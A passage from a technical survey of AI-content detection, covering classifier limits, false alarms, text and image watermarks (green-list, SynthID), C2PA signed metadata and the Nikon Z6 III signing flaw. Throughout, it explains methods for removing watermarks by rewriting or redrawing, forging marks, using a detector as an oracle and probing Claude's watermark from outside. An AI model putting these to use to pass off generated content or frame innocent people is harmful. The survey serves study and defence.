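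| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The theorem is true of any two kinds of text, so it cannot be used to determine how large TV is for real models and writers. To conclude that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues had to assume that better models write more like people. They supported this assumption with experiments on a small artificial language and on GPT-2 models of increasing size, in which their estimates of TV fell as the models grew. They acknowledged that measuring TV for real text is extremely difficult.

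Mitchell and colleagues doubted the assumption because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest public models they tried. They suggested that newer training methods might weaken the link between a model's ability and how closely its writing resembles human writing. Developers now train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a style that people rate highly may be quite unlike the way anyone writes.

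Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the theorem but argued that it was too pessimistic when the examiner has several texts from one source. Suppose a habit appears in 60% of an AI account's posts and 40% of a person's, and the posts are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.2, and a detector that checks one post for this habit is right 60% of the time. If it checks 25 independent posts from the same account and goes by the majority, it is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 posts about 98%.

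In general, the TV between whole sets of texts approaches 1 exponentially as the sets grow. In their theorem, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², so it rises steeply as the model's text gets closer to human writing. A longer text can help in the same way as more samples. In an experiment with a simple classifier, using two samples instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

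This result also assumes that all the samples come from the same source, so it doesn't cover a person who writes some posts and generates others. The basic theorem requires the samples to be independent. Chakraborty and colleagues proved a version for related samples, such as sentences on one topic, but it needs more of them. Their ideal detector also uses the exact probability that each text came from a model or a person, which no real detector has. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, also describes the original conclusion as pessimistic because it left out text length and the number of samples. The result is much more useful to a platform investigating a suspected bot account with thousands of posts than to a teacher with one essay.

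### Paraphrasing and searching a log

Krishna and colleagues built a separate model to paraphrase AI-written text, applied it once to each text, and tested whether detectors still caught the result. At a 1% false-alarm rate, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of GPT-2's passages before paraphrasing and 4.6% after the strongest paraphrasing. The detection rate of OpenAI's classifier on GPT-3.5's passages fell from 30% to 15.6%. Most paraphrases kept the original meaning.

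As a defence, they proposed a searchable log of everything an AI company's models write, an outside record like the GIA files used to identify diamonds whose inscriptions had been polished off. A search finds the stored text most similar to the one in question and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. An unaltered copy always matches. The AUROC limit does not apply, because the log contains information that isn't in the text.

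With 15 million texts in the log and a 1% false-alarm rate, the search still caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, down from 98.3% and 90.0% with 1 million texts. ChatGPT was getting about 2 billion visits a month at the time. If each visit produced one response, the larger log would have held less than 1% of a month's responses. Krishna and colleagues thought the storage was manageable, at about 5 terabytes a month, but nobody outside an AI company could test a log of that size.

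Privacy is a larger problem, because the company has to keep its users' conversations, and anyone who can search the log may be able to learn something about what other people generated. Krishna and colleagues suggested limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, who would get only a yes or no. Each company can search only its own log, and nobody logs the text that people generate with open models on their own computers. The search also works poorly on very short passages, and it can flag a famous human text, such as the Gettysburg Address, if a model has recited it.

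Sadasivan and colleagues found two further weaknesses. Repeated paraphrasing reduced the share of AI texts that a log search caught from nearly 100% to below 60%, with a log of only 1,000 AI texts, but human raters judged that only about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well. The researchers also showed that someone can plant a near-copy of a human-written text in the log, which makes the search flag the original. This worked every time, so a malicious accuser could frame an innocent writer.

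### False alarms in current text classifiers

Recent tests on older human writing have found very few false alarms. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, gave Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero 306 abstracts of papers published between 2013 and 2015, before language models could have written them. Neither detector flagged any as AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the same two detectors made no errors on 200 human texts or on unedited texts from recent models.

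A detector that makes no errors on 200 or 306 texts could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages (0.01%) from a control period used as a baseline for human writing. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, about 8%.

The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% false-alarm rate matters when most writers are honest. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which models wrote 1,000, and the detector catches 90% of those. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag 900 AI essays and 90 human ones, so about one accusation in eleven would be false. At 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about one essay.

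Old abstracts and web pages may make detectors look better than they are, because developers could have trained on some of them, as Sadasivan and colleagues suspected of earlier detectors. Private writing is a better test. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. They counted only essays that GPTZero labelled AI-written with high confidence, which keeps false alarms low but misses more AI-written essays. By this measure, GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT.

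Detectors can still disagree about recent writing, whose true origin is often unknown. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-made. They disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled AI-made and GPTZero labelled human-written. The comparison cannot show which detector was right, but an editor who relied on one could have reached a different conclusion with the other.

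### Light rewriting and "humanizers"

Karr and colleagues also asked a current model, Gemini 3 Flash, to rewrite each abstract or write a new one from the full article. They then put all the texts through a "humanizer", software that companies sell to make AI text look human. The table gives the results for the 2013 to 2015 papers.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
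| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Model's rewrite of the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Model's rewrite, with the article for context | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| New abstract that the model wrote from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| All three kinds of AI text, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Pangram caught 97.4% of the new abstracts without flagging any originals. By the inequality behind the AUROC limit, the TV between the two kinds of text was therefore probably about 0.97. In this test, at least, a current model's unedited writing was still so different from the human writing that the limit allowed good detection.

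The results after the humanizer are much worse. These two detectors failed, but a detector trained on the humanizer's output might do better, so the results don't prove that detection had become impossible. Karr and colleagues tested only one generator and one humanizer, and did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning. A careful cheat would have to check that, which would make cheating less convenient.

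Karr and colleagues argue that honest writers who use AI for editing face a greater risk of punishment than cheats who use a humanizer. The flag rates support this, but most of the flags on rewritten abstracts were correct about the wording. The model had been free to rephrase everything and was even told to make the prose sound more human. It would be a mistake to treat a flag as proof that the ideas were also the model's. Nobody tested corrections limited to grammar, which might produce far fewer flags.

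Results also varied by subject. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 26.6% in theology but only 2.1% in chemistry. Theologians may use AI more, or the detector may be more likely to flag their writing style. For papers this recent, the two explanations can't be separated.

### Writers working in a second language

The best-known complaint about AI detectors is that they misclassify second-language writing as AI-made. In a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, which Hans and colleagues cite, commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. A likely reason is that learners use common words and simple constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict.

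Newer evidence is much more favourable. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero made more false alarms for international applicants, or for those who had taken TOEFL or a similar exam. But applicants to a selective master's programme probably write better English than most people who take TOEFL, so the result may not apply to beginners.

A classifier can have the same false-alarm rate for two groups and still flag one group more often. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones, a difference that Isley and colleagues attribute to greater use of AI by international applicants. A university that acted on the flags would still reject or investigate a much larger share of its international applicants.

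Human readers are not an obvious alternative to classifiers. When the programme's admissions staff judged which essays were AI-written, their AUROC was 0.70, measured against GPTZero's labels. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, and the difference remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for quality and for GPTZero's label. An applicant wrongly suspected of using AI can therefore lose marks without being accused.

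Detectors are also weaker in languages other than English. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of AI texts in those languages, and the open detector caught 36.3%.

### Image classifiers and new generators

Published image detectors do much worse on new generators than on old ones. *GenShield* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.93% for its detector on a benchmark of older systems such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026 and matched them with an equal number of real images. They tested 15 detectors as released, and most were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Several seldom flagged real images only because they flagged almost nothing, and three of these caught at most 0.2% of the generated images.

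Retraining helped a great deal. After training on 5% of the collection, Ding and colleagues' own detector had the highest accuracy on the rest, but it did much worse on two other collections.

| Images tested | Accuracy | False alarms | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of AIGI-26, from the same generators as the training images | 88.5% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| DailyBench | 69.8% | 25.7% | 34.7% |
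| Treasure-37 | 68.3% | 47.4% | 16.0% |

The detector's accuracy ranged from 65.6% to 81.6% on nine generators it had not trained on. The other collections contain different real images as well as different generators, so new generators don't explain the whole decline. With a false-alarm rate of 47.4%, the detector would be useless for accusing anyone. The tests used still images, and error rates for video could be quite different.

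How well detectors recognized images from GPT-Image-1.5 depended heavily on whether they had trained on examples. Ding and colleagues' detector, which had, almost always ranked that model's images above real ones for likelihood of being AI-made. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) gives results for 12 detectors that had not, and none was more than 77.5% accurate. One of them, B-Free, was 98.9% accurate on images from the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 60.2% accurate on those from GPT-Image-1.5. On the newer GPT-Image-2, the 12 detectors' accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 76.4%.

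The same thing happens with scientific figures. According to *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on figures from one generator was 97.57% accurate on that generator's figures and 28.40% accurate on another's. When trained on both, it averaged 95.58%. Retraining therefore works, but only after developers have collected examples from the new generator. Until then, people can pass off the new generator's images as genuine much more easily.

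These results do not prove that images are harder to classify than text. The best text results come from commercial products that developers keep updating, while the image tests used published research detectors, many of them unchanged for years. A company that retrained its image classifier after every major generator release would probably do better, but it would still lag behind each new generator.

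## How watermarks work and how they have been attacked, 2022 to 2026

Watermarking avoids the delay of retraining a classifier for each new generator, because the company that runs the generator adds the signal and knows what to look for. However, other people can try to remove the signal or add it to content the generator never made.

### Counting favoured words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a text watermarking scheme that researchers still use as a standard target for attacks. Before the model picks each token, software seeds a random number generator with the previous token and a secret key. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. The lists change at every token, but anyone with the key can rebuild them.

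The simplest version bans red tokens, which damages the text. After "Barack", for instance, the next word is almost always "Obama", which would be on the red list half the time. The practical version adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token. Setting δ = 2 multiplies each green token's probability relative to a red one by about 7.4. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words and only one is green, it then picks the green one 88% of the time. A red word that had a 99.9% chance before the change still has about 99.3%, even if every alternative is green.

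The detector needs the key but not the model. It counts the green tokens and calculates a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The score is how many standard deviations G is above the number expected by chance. A writer who doesn't know the key will score above 4 only about three times in 100,000. Developers can calculate this false alarm rate from probability, but they have to measure a classifier's rate on human writing. The calculation doesn't hold for text that repeats a phrase many times, because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. The detector can avoid these false alarms by counting each pair once.

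With δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts. In most of the texts they missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating memorised text.

### How editing weakens the score

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-word text contains 130 green words, treating each word as one token. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 4.2 and the detector flags the text. An editor then replaces the second half with their own words. The first half still has 65 green words and the new half has about 50 by chance. The total of 115 gives a z of 2.1, which about one human text in 60 would reach. An 800-word text with the same proportion of green words would have a z of 4.2.

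Edits weaken the watermark more when they are scattered through the text. Each list depends on the previous word, so replacing one word also changes the list for the next. If an editor replaces half the words at random positions, only about a quarter of the original pairs of adjacent words survive.

| Text | Words | Green words | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Half replaced, in one block | 200 | 115 | 2.1 |
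| Half replaced, in one block | 800 | 460 | 4.2 |
| Half replaced, at random positions | 200 | about 108 | 1.1 |
| Half replaced, at random positions | 3,200 | 1,720 | 4.2 |
| All replaced | Any length | About half | About 0 |

For a given share of green words, z grows with the square root of the text's length, so a long enough text can make up for even fairly heavy editing. It can't make up for a complete rewrite, which reduces the share of green words to what chance would give.

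### SynthID-Text's tournaments

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that a watermark should leave the model's probabilities unchanged and alter only the source of the randomness used to choose each word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) classifies both Claude's watermark and SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind scheme that Anthropic adapted, as watermarks of this type.

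*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the knockout tournament that SynthID-Text uses to pick each word. The model draws a set of candidates using its ordinary probabilities, so likely words appear many times. For each round, the software computes a 0 or a 1 for each candidate from a secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate word. Candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and a random draw settles ties. The winner of the last round goes into the text. A detector with the keys recalculates these values for the text it is checking. They average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text.

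The default setting has 30 rounds with two candidates in each match, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). Run literally, that would take more than a billion candidates for every word. Software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities, using a formula given in *Watermark Smoothing Attacks against Language Models* (2024). Take Anthropic's example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", and suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%. One round has these effects:

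| Value for "overcast" | Value for "grey" | Chance of "overcast" | Chance of "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 40% |

The four cases are equally likely, so "overcast" still has a 60% chance on average. This is why the scheme doesn't have to make the writing worse. Anthropic cites a test in which Google served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings.

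If one word is almost certain, nearly all the candidates are the same and the tournament has little effect. The mark is therefore weak in computer code, factual passages and human text that a model has only proofread. It is also weak in short texts. *TextSeal* (2026) measures SynthID-Text with a score built like the z-score above, so evidence of the mark also grows with the length of the text.

### How image watermarks work

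SynthID-Image, Google DeepMind's image scheme, uses two neural networks. An encoder makes small changes to a finished picture, and a decoder looks for them. Nobody designs the pattern by hand. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how the developers train the two networks together to minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

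Here x is a picture, f is the encoder and g is the decoder. The symbol τ stands for a random alteration, such as cropping, rotation, compression or a colour filter, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The condition on the right limits the visible difference, d, between the original and the marked picture. The developers check that limit by asking people to look for flaws, because automatic measures of quality proved unreliable.

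A more visible mark would survive more editing and could carry a longer message. The version Google offers to partners hides 136 bits, enough to identify a customer or a model, in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Its false-alarm rate can't be calculated from probability alone, as the green list's can, so developers have to set the threshold using a large collection of unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues compared the partner version with its rivals at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would still mean 1,000 false alarms in a million ordinary photographs.

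Other schemes put the watermark, a secret pattern, in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. The model removes the noise in steps until a picture appears, and the detector runs this process backwards to estimate the starting noise. These schemes don't alter a finished picture, but each detector works for only one kind of generator and usually takes longer. Google chose to mark finished pictures largely because one detector could then cover all its present and future generators.

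### Watermarks that nobody can see without the key

Cryptographers have a strict definition of an undetectable watermark. A program without the key receives as many marked and unmarked samples as it can use, then has to classify a new sample as marked or unmarked. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir proposed a text watermark that meets this standard. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a guarantee also rules out any average loss of quality, because a program that graded writing could otherwise tell marked text from unmarked text. The guarantee also makes the pattern harder to learn and forge, which *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) gives as a reason for recent interest in undetectable watermarks. That paper presents a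 practical scheme and a separate theoretical one, and formally proves only the theoretical one undetectable.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) describes a watermark for images made by Stable Diffusion 2.1, which starts from 16,384 random numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative. The watermark keeps the size of each number but takes its sign from a coded message that looks random without the key. The code corrects errors, so the detector can still read the message if some signs have changed.

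An undetectable watermark can still be removed. An attacker who knows that a scheme stores its signal in the signs can concentrate small changes there, even without being able to tell a marked image from an unmarked one.

### Why no watermark can resist every attacker

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the output. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which scheme the company uses.

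One assumption is that the attacker can judge quality, at least up to the level of the model's own output. Checking an essay is usually no harder than writing one, and the watermarked model itself could do the grading. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving the quality. A much weaker model can suggest these changes.

The attacker makes one change after another, keeping only those that don't lower the quality, which produces a random walk among good answers to the same prompt. If small changes connect the good answers, a long enough walk ends at an answer that is independent of the starting point and therefore of the watermark key. The detector can then flag that answer only as often as it flags text from people who never used the model, so a lower false-alarm rate helps the attacker. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a long enough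 walk would succeed at least 99.997% of the time.

Both such a walk and a watermark need a prompt with several good answers. If a prompt has only one, such as a set of equations with one solution in a fixed format, the attacker can't change the answer, but the model can't watermark it either. Zhang and colleagues also expect better models to help attackers. A user could add so many arbitrary conditions to a request that only one good answer satisfied them all, and the model would have no choices left in which to hide a signal.

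They tested the attack on three text watermarking schemes using the language model Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 then compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1, a strong preference for the original, to +1.

| Scheme | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, another favoured-word scheme | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
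| EXP, a keyed choice of random numbers | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The quality scores are close to zero, but they cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded.

The theorem doesn't establish how many changes a real attacker would have to make, and a long series of changes could take more work than writing a new essay. The final answer has to be as good as the original but need not mean the same thing. That is fine for a student who wants any essay that would get the same grade, but less useful to someone who wants to pass off one particular picture. The theorem also doesn't cover what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified amount of change. These can still catch people who copy and paste, and can make cheating more of a nuisance.

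Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept that a determined attacker can remove a watermark. They propose certificates and signed detector reports that do not claim universal robustness.

### Removing text watermarks

Attackers can defeat today's text schemes without a long random walk. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested five ways of removing marks from six schemes on three open models. The most effective, taking quality into account, was to have another language model rewrite the text once. This required no key, detector or access to the original model. An automatic grader scored the results, and a score of at least 3 counted as acceptable. The table gives the range across the three models for continuations of web pages.

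| Scheme | Detected before the rewrite | Mark removed, among detected texts | Mark removed with acceptable quality, among all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 92–100% | 67–88% | 57–78% |
| Unigram | 77–86% | 75–98% | 53–78% |
| SIR | 55–91% | 69–96% | 40–63% |
| UW | 83–94% | 92–100% | 75–82% |
| DIP | 72–84% | 90–96% | 61–76% |
| SynthID-Text | 93–99% | 81–97% | 76–85% |

The highest possible value in the last column is lower for schemes whose detectors missed many texts before the rewrite, which is part of the reason SIR looks comparatively strong. SynthID-Text was easy to detect and easy to remove. On two of the models, the detector found the mark in 192 of 200 passages before the rewrite. Rewriting removed it from 178 of those, and 170 of the rewritten passages were acceptable.

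Counting removals alone can exaggerate the danger of an attack. A method that edits individual words, using probabilities from the marked model, removed SynthID-Text from 186 of 191 passages, but only 49 were still acceptable. Detection also depends on the kind of text. With a set of general instructions in place of web pages, the SynthID-Text detector found the watermark in only 113 of 200 passages before any attack.

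*Vaporizer* (2026) shows how much results depend on the attack. Pegasus, a paraphrasing program, removed the mark from 23% of texts under the scheme that held up best in the tests, while the other methods removed it from only 3 to 5% on average. Pegasus also lowered a measure of similarity to the original by 12 to 16% across the schemes. A designer who tested a watermark only against swapped words and synonyms could easily conclude that it was robust.

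Designers have replied in two ways. *Look It Up* (2026), which presents a scheme for hiding a longer message in text, points out that someone who can rewrite a text well can often generate an unmarked one from scratch. It therefore tests the scheme against edits to 10% of the tokens. The hardest of these edits was inserting words, after which the scheme recovered the right message nearly 60% of the time. Anthropic concedes that replacing every word will remove its mark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated.

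Anthropic's point is reasonable when a person does the rewriting. If another model does it, as in the tests by Li and colleagues, the result is clearly AI-made but no longer carries the first model's mark. *Look It Up* gives a stronger reply, but concedes that a text watermark can't stop anyone with a capable unmarked model. Li and colleagues marked and attacked small open models, so the figures for a commercial model could differ.

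### Removing image watermarks

An attacker can remove many image watermarks by having a generator redraw the picture. The generator has learned what ordinary pictures look like, and the hidden pattern isn't part of that, so the new version tends to omit it. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025) proves that marks in the pixels can't survive an idealised version of this process. Designers used to argue that real redrawing damages the picture too much to be a practical attack. *WaTeRFlow* (2025), for example, reports that enough noise to suppress its mark severely degrades the picture.

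*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes that answer less convincing. It describes an attack on nine watermarking schemes, including some that mark the finished picture and some that mark the starting noise. After the attack, the detectors read an average of 53.14% of the hidden bits correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Cao and colleagues report no visible loss of image quality. The attack uses a public image generator and needs no access to the watermark's detector.

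They also removed SynthID-Image's mark from all 20 pictures they tried, using Google's Gemini to check the results. Twenty pictures are enough to show a serious weakness, but the true success rate could be as low as about 86%.

Attacks have also become faster. UnMarker, an attack published in 2025 that also works without feedback from a detector, takes more than 600 seconds per picture, according to Cao and colleagues, and fails against marks in the starting noise. The faster version of MarkNull takes half a second per picture, so one machine could process about 170,000 pictures a day. It uses about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory.

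Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that perfect security was impossible and that they aimed to make attacks without inside access too expensive to run at scale. They trained SynthID-Image to resist weaker redrawing methods. If MarkNull works as well on large numbers of pictures, Google has not achieved that aim against it. As a partial defence, Cao and colleagues suggest a separate detector that recognises pictures their attack has altered. It would reveal tampering, but attackers could try to evade it too.

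### Forging watermarks

Forging a watermark can harm innocent people more than removing one can. A forged watermark can make a real photograph look AI-made, or falsely attribute an offensive picture to a company or customer.

For some schemes that mark the starting noise, a forger needs only one marked picture and a freely available diffusion model, without access to the company's generator or any knowledge of the watermarking method. *CSGuard* (2026) explains that the forger can then make a new picture of something else that carries the original mark. The detector finds a valid mark and attributes the forgery to whoever made the first picture. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) warns that a company could wrongly accuse an ordinary user of creating harmful content.

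AI companies may use watermarks to filter AI-made pictures out of their training data. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) describes forgeries that defeat this filtering by making unmarked pictures appear marked.

Text forgery usually takes more work, because the forger has to learn which words the key favours. Li and colleagues tested two methods on the green-list scheme. In the first, the forger sent the marked model many specially written requests and read the probabilities it assigned to each token. The detector accepted 98 to 100% of these forgeries, and 47 to 64% both passed the detector and were of acceptable quality. In the second, the forger worked from collected samples of the model's writing, and the detector accepted at most 1% of the forgeries. A company can therefore make forgery harder by withholding token probabilities.

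Withholding them is not a complete defence. *DITTO* (2025) trains a second model on the marked model's output, so the second model learns the watermark along with the style. The attack worked against both the green list and SynthID-Text, with no clear loss of quality as the forged signal became stronger.

To prevent forgery, SynthID-Image makes each mark depend on the picture, so that a pattern copied from one picture should fail on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint of one that the company's generators made. The company can't keep every fingerprint forever, though, because storage costs money and accidental matches become more common as the database grows. *CSGuard* and *Reject and Report* instead propose watermarks meant to reveal forgery by themselves. Both papers date from 2026, so other researchers have had little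 time to attack these watermarks.

### What a detector or a key gives an attacker

Someone who has the key to a green-list watermark can see which words carry the signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that an attacker who knows the lists can turn two green tokens red with each change, the one they replace and the one after it. By that reasoning, in a 1,000-token text in which every token is green, about 220 well-chosen changes would bring z below 4, compared with about 440 carefully spaced changes without the key. The key also makes forgery easy, since anyone who has it can write or edit any text to include enough green words.

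A company can let the public check for a mark without publishing such a key. Some schemes use a cryptographic signature, which anyone can verify but only the company can create. This protects against forgery, but the signature is easy to destroy. In *Vaporizer*'s tests of one such scheme, every attack removed the mark from every text.

Even a detector that returns only yes or no helps an attacker. They can keep rewriting a text until the result is no, whereas without the detector they couldn't be sure that the mark was gone. If each rewrite had a two-in-three chance of removing the mark and the attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 96% of the time, and the attacker would know which version to use.

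An attacker who gets enough answers from a detector can also learn how it works. An earlier defence for marks in the starting noise used one secret transformation for all images to hide which changes would defeat the detector. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker can reconstruct this transformation from a single batch of questions, then use it against every later image. Limiting the number of questions per account may not help, because the attacker can prepare the batch in advance and spread it over many accounts.

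One proposed scheme uses a fresh transformation for each image. It comes with a proof that an attacker who asks all their questions in one batch can do no better than someone who adds random noise about 1.4 times as strong. The proof is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change the image's underlying noise. It doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each question after seeing the last answer.

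Publishing the detector's software gives attackers even more information. Gowal and colleagues write that watermarks then become particularly easy to remove, and that designers should concentrate on preventing forgery. Designers can update a detector after an attack appears, but they can't change the watermarks in pictures that people have already shared.

Companies can reduce these risks by restricting access. Anthropic currently limits its text detector to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, along with some business customers, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's claims. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) argues that users reasonably assume the worst when nobody independent can test those claims.

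Desyatirikov tried to test, without a key or a detector, Anthropic's claim that it had watermarked Claude Fable 5.1. Desyatirikov started with a method from *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), which involves repeatedly prompting a model to finish a sentence with one of four words and looking for preferences that depend on the text just before. The method had detected SynthID-Text on models that the testers had watermarked themselves, but ten versions of it found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1.

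In a redesigned test, the rate at which Fable chose a particular word varied by 57 percentage points depending on one digit in the preceding number, compared with 7 and 12 points in two other Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. The formal result was still inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused requests with some digits more often than others. An open model without a watermark also varied by 59 points in a similar test.

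Better evidence came in November 2026, after Anthropic said it had begun marking the two other models. On the same prompts, the variation in Sonnet 5 rose from 12 to 47 points, in nearly the same pattern as Fable's and without any refusals. Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. Desyatirikov thinks the most likely explanation is that Fable carries a watermark and shares its keys with other Claude models. If so, an attacker who worked out the pattern in one model could use it against several.

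## Watermarks and signed metadata in use, 2021 to 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now add hidden watermarks, signed metadata or both to much of what their models produce. Signed metadata came into general use first. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded the C2PA coalition in February 2021 and published the first version of its metadata standard in January 2022.

### How a C2PA record grows

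Before a company can sign files, it needs a certificate from a recognised authority confirming that a particular key belongs to it. When a news photographer then takes a picture with one of the company's cameras, the camera records when and how it made the picture, computes a hash of the image and signs both.

When an editor later crops the picture, the pixels change and the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports C2PA keeps the camera's record and adds another, which describes the crop and points back to the original. The software hashes the new version and signs the new record with its own key. After several edits, the file carries a chain of signed records.

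A viewer's program checks the hash and the signature, then looks for the signer's certificate authority on a list of trusted ones. The list is needed because anyone can make their own certificate and sign a false statement with it. OpenAI gives developers a sample result for an image that lists the signer, the model and the time of generation, and labels the record "trusted".

Certificates expire, and issuers can revoke them early. A trusted timestamp proves that a signature existed by a certain time, so viewers can keep accepting pictures signed while the certificate was valid. Canon (2026) included timestamps in the system for news organisations that it began rolling out in May, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

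A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show that the signed statement is true.

### Losing the record

Metadata is easy to lose. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes. Metadata is also easy to remove on purpose. The blogger mvidmar (2026) describes using three clicks to remove the C2PA data from an image made by OpenAI's GPT-image-2.

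Once a platform has stripped the records, a checker can't tell a signed news photograph from a generated picture. A news agency that wants people to believe its photograph can publish the signed original elsewhere, but a person passing off a generated picture as real benefits from the loss of the record. C2PA is therefore more useful for proving that a picture is genuine than for catching a fake.

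### The Nikon Z6 III

Signed records can also be wrong. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6 III camera that let registered owners sign their photographs. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the signing service, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported on 5 September.

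The flaw was in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines frames into one picture. Horshack started a multiple exposure with a frame from a second Z6 III that had no certificate, and the certified camera signed the result. He then tried an AI-made image of a pug flying an airliner. According to his account, quoted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, he wrote a program to encode the image in Nikon's raw format, grafted the data onto a raw file from the second camera, and used the multiple-exposure mode to get a signed JPEG. An online C2PA checker accepted it.

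The camera had put a valid signature on a false account of where the picture came from. The file was intact, and Horshack hadn't broken the cryptography.

Later in September, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service. Honest photographers could therefore no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of origin. Timestamps couldn't have preserved that proof, because the flaw had existed since the service began.

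Revocation didn't fully solve the problem. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera kept its certificate until the owner next synchronised it with Nikon's cloud service, so owners could keep signing pictures if they didn't synchronise. Checking tools also didn't look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made them do so, his false pictures failed verification. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites still accepted the pictures. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could, and he asked the developers of one open-source tool to turn the check on by default.

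### OpenAI adds SynthID to its images

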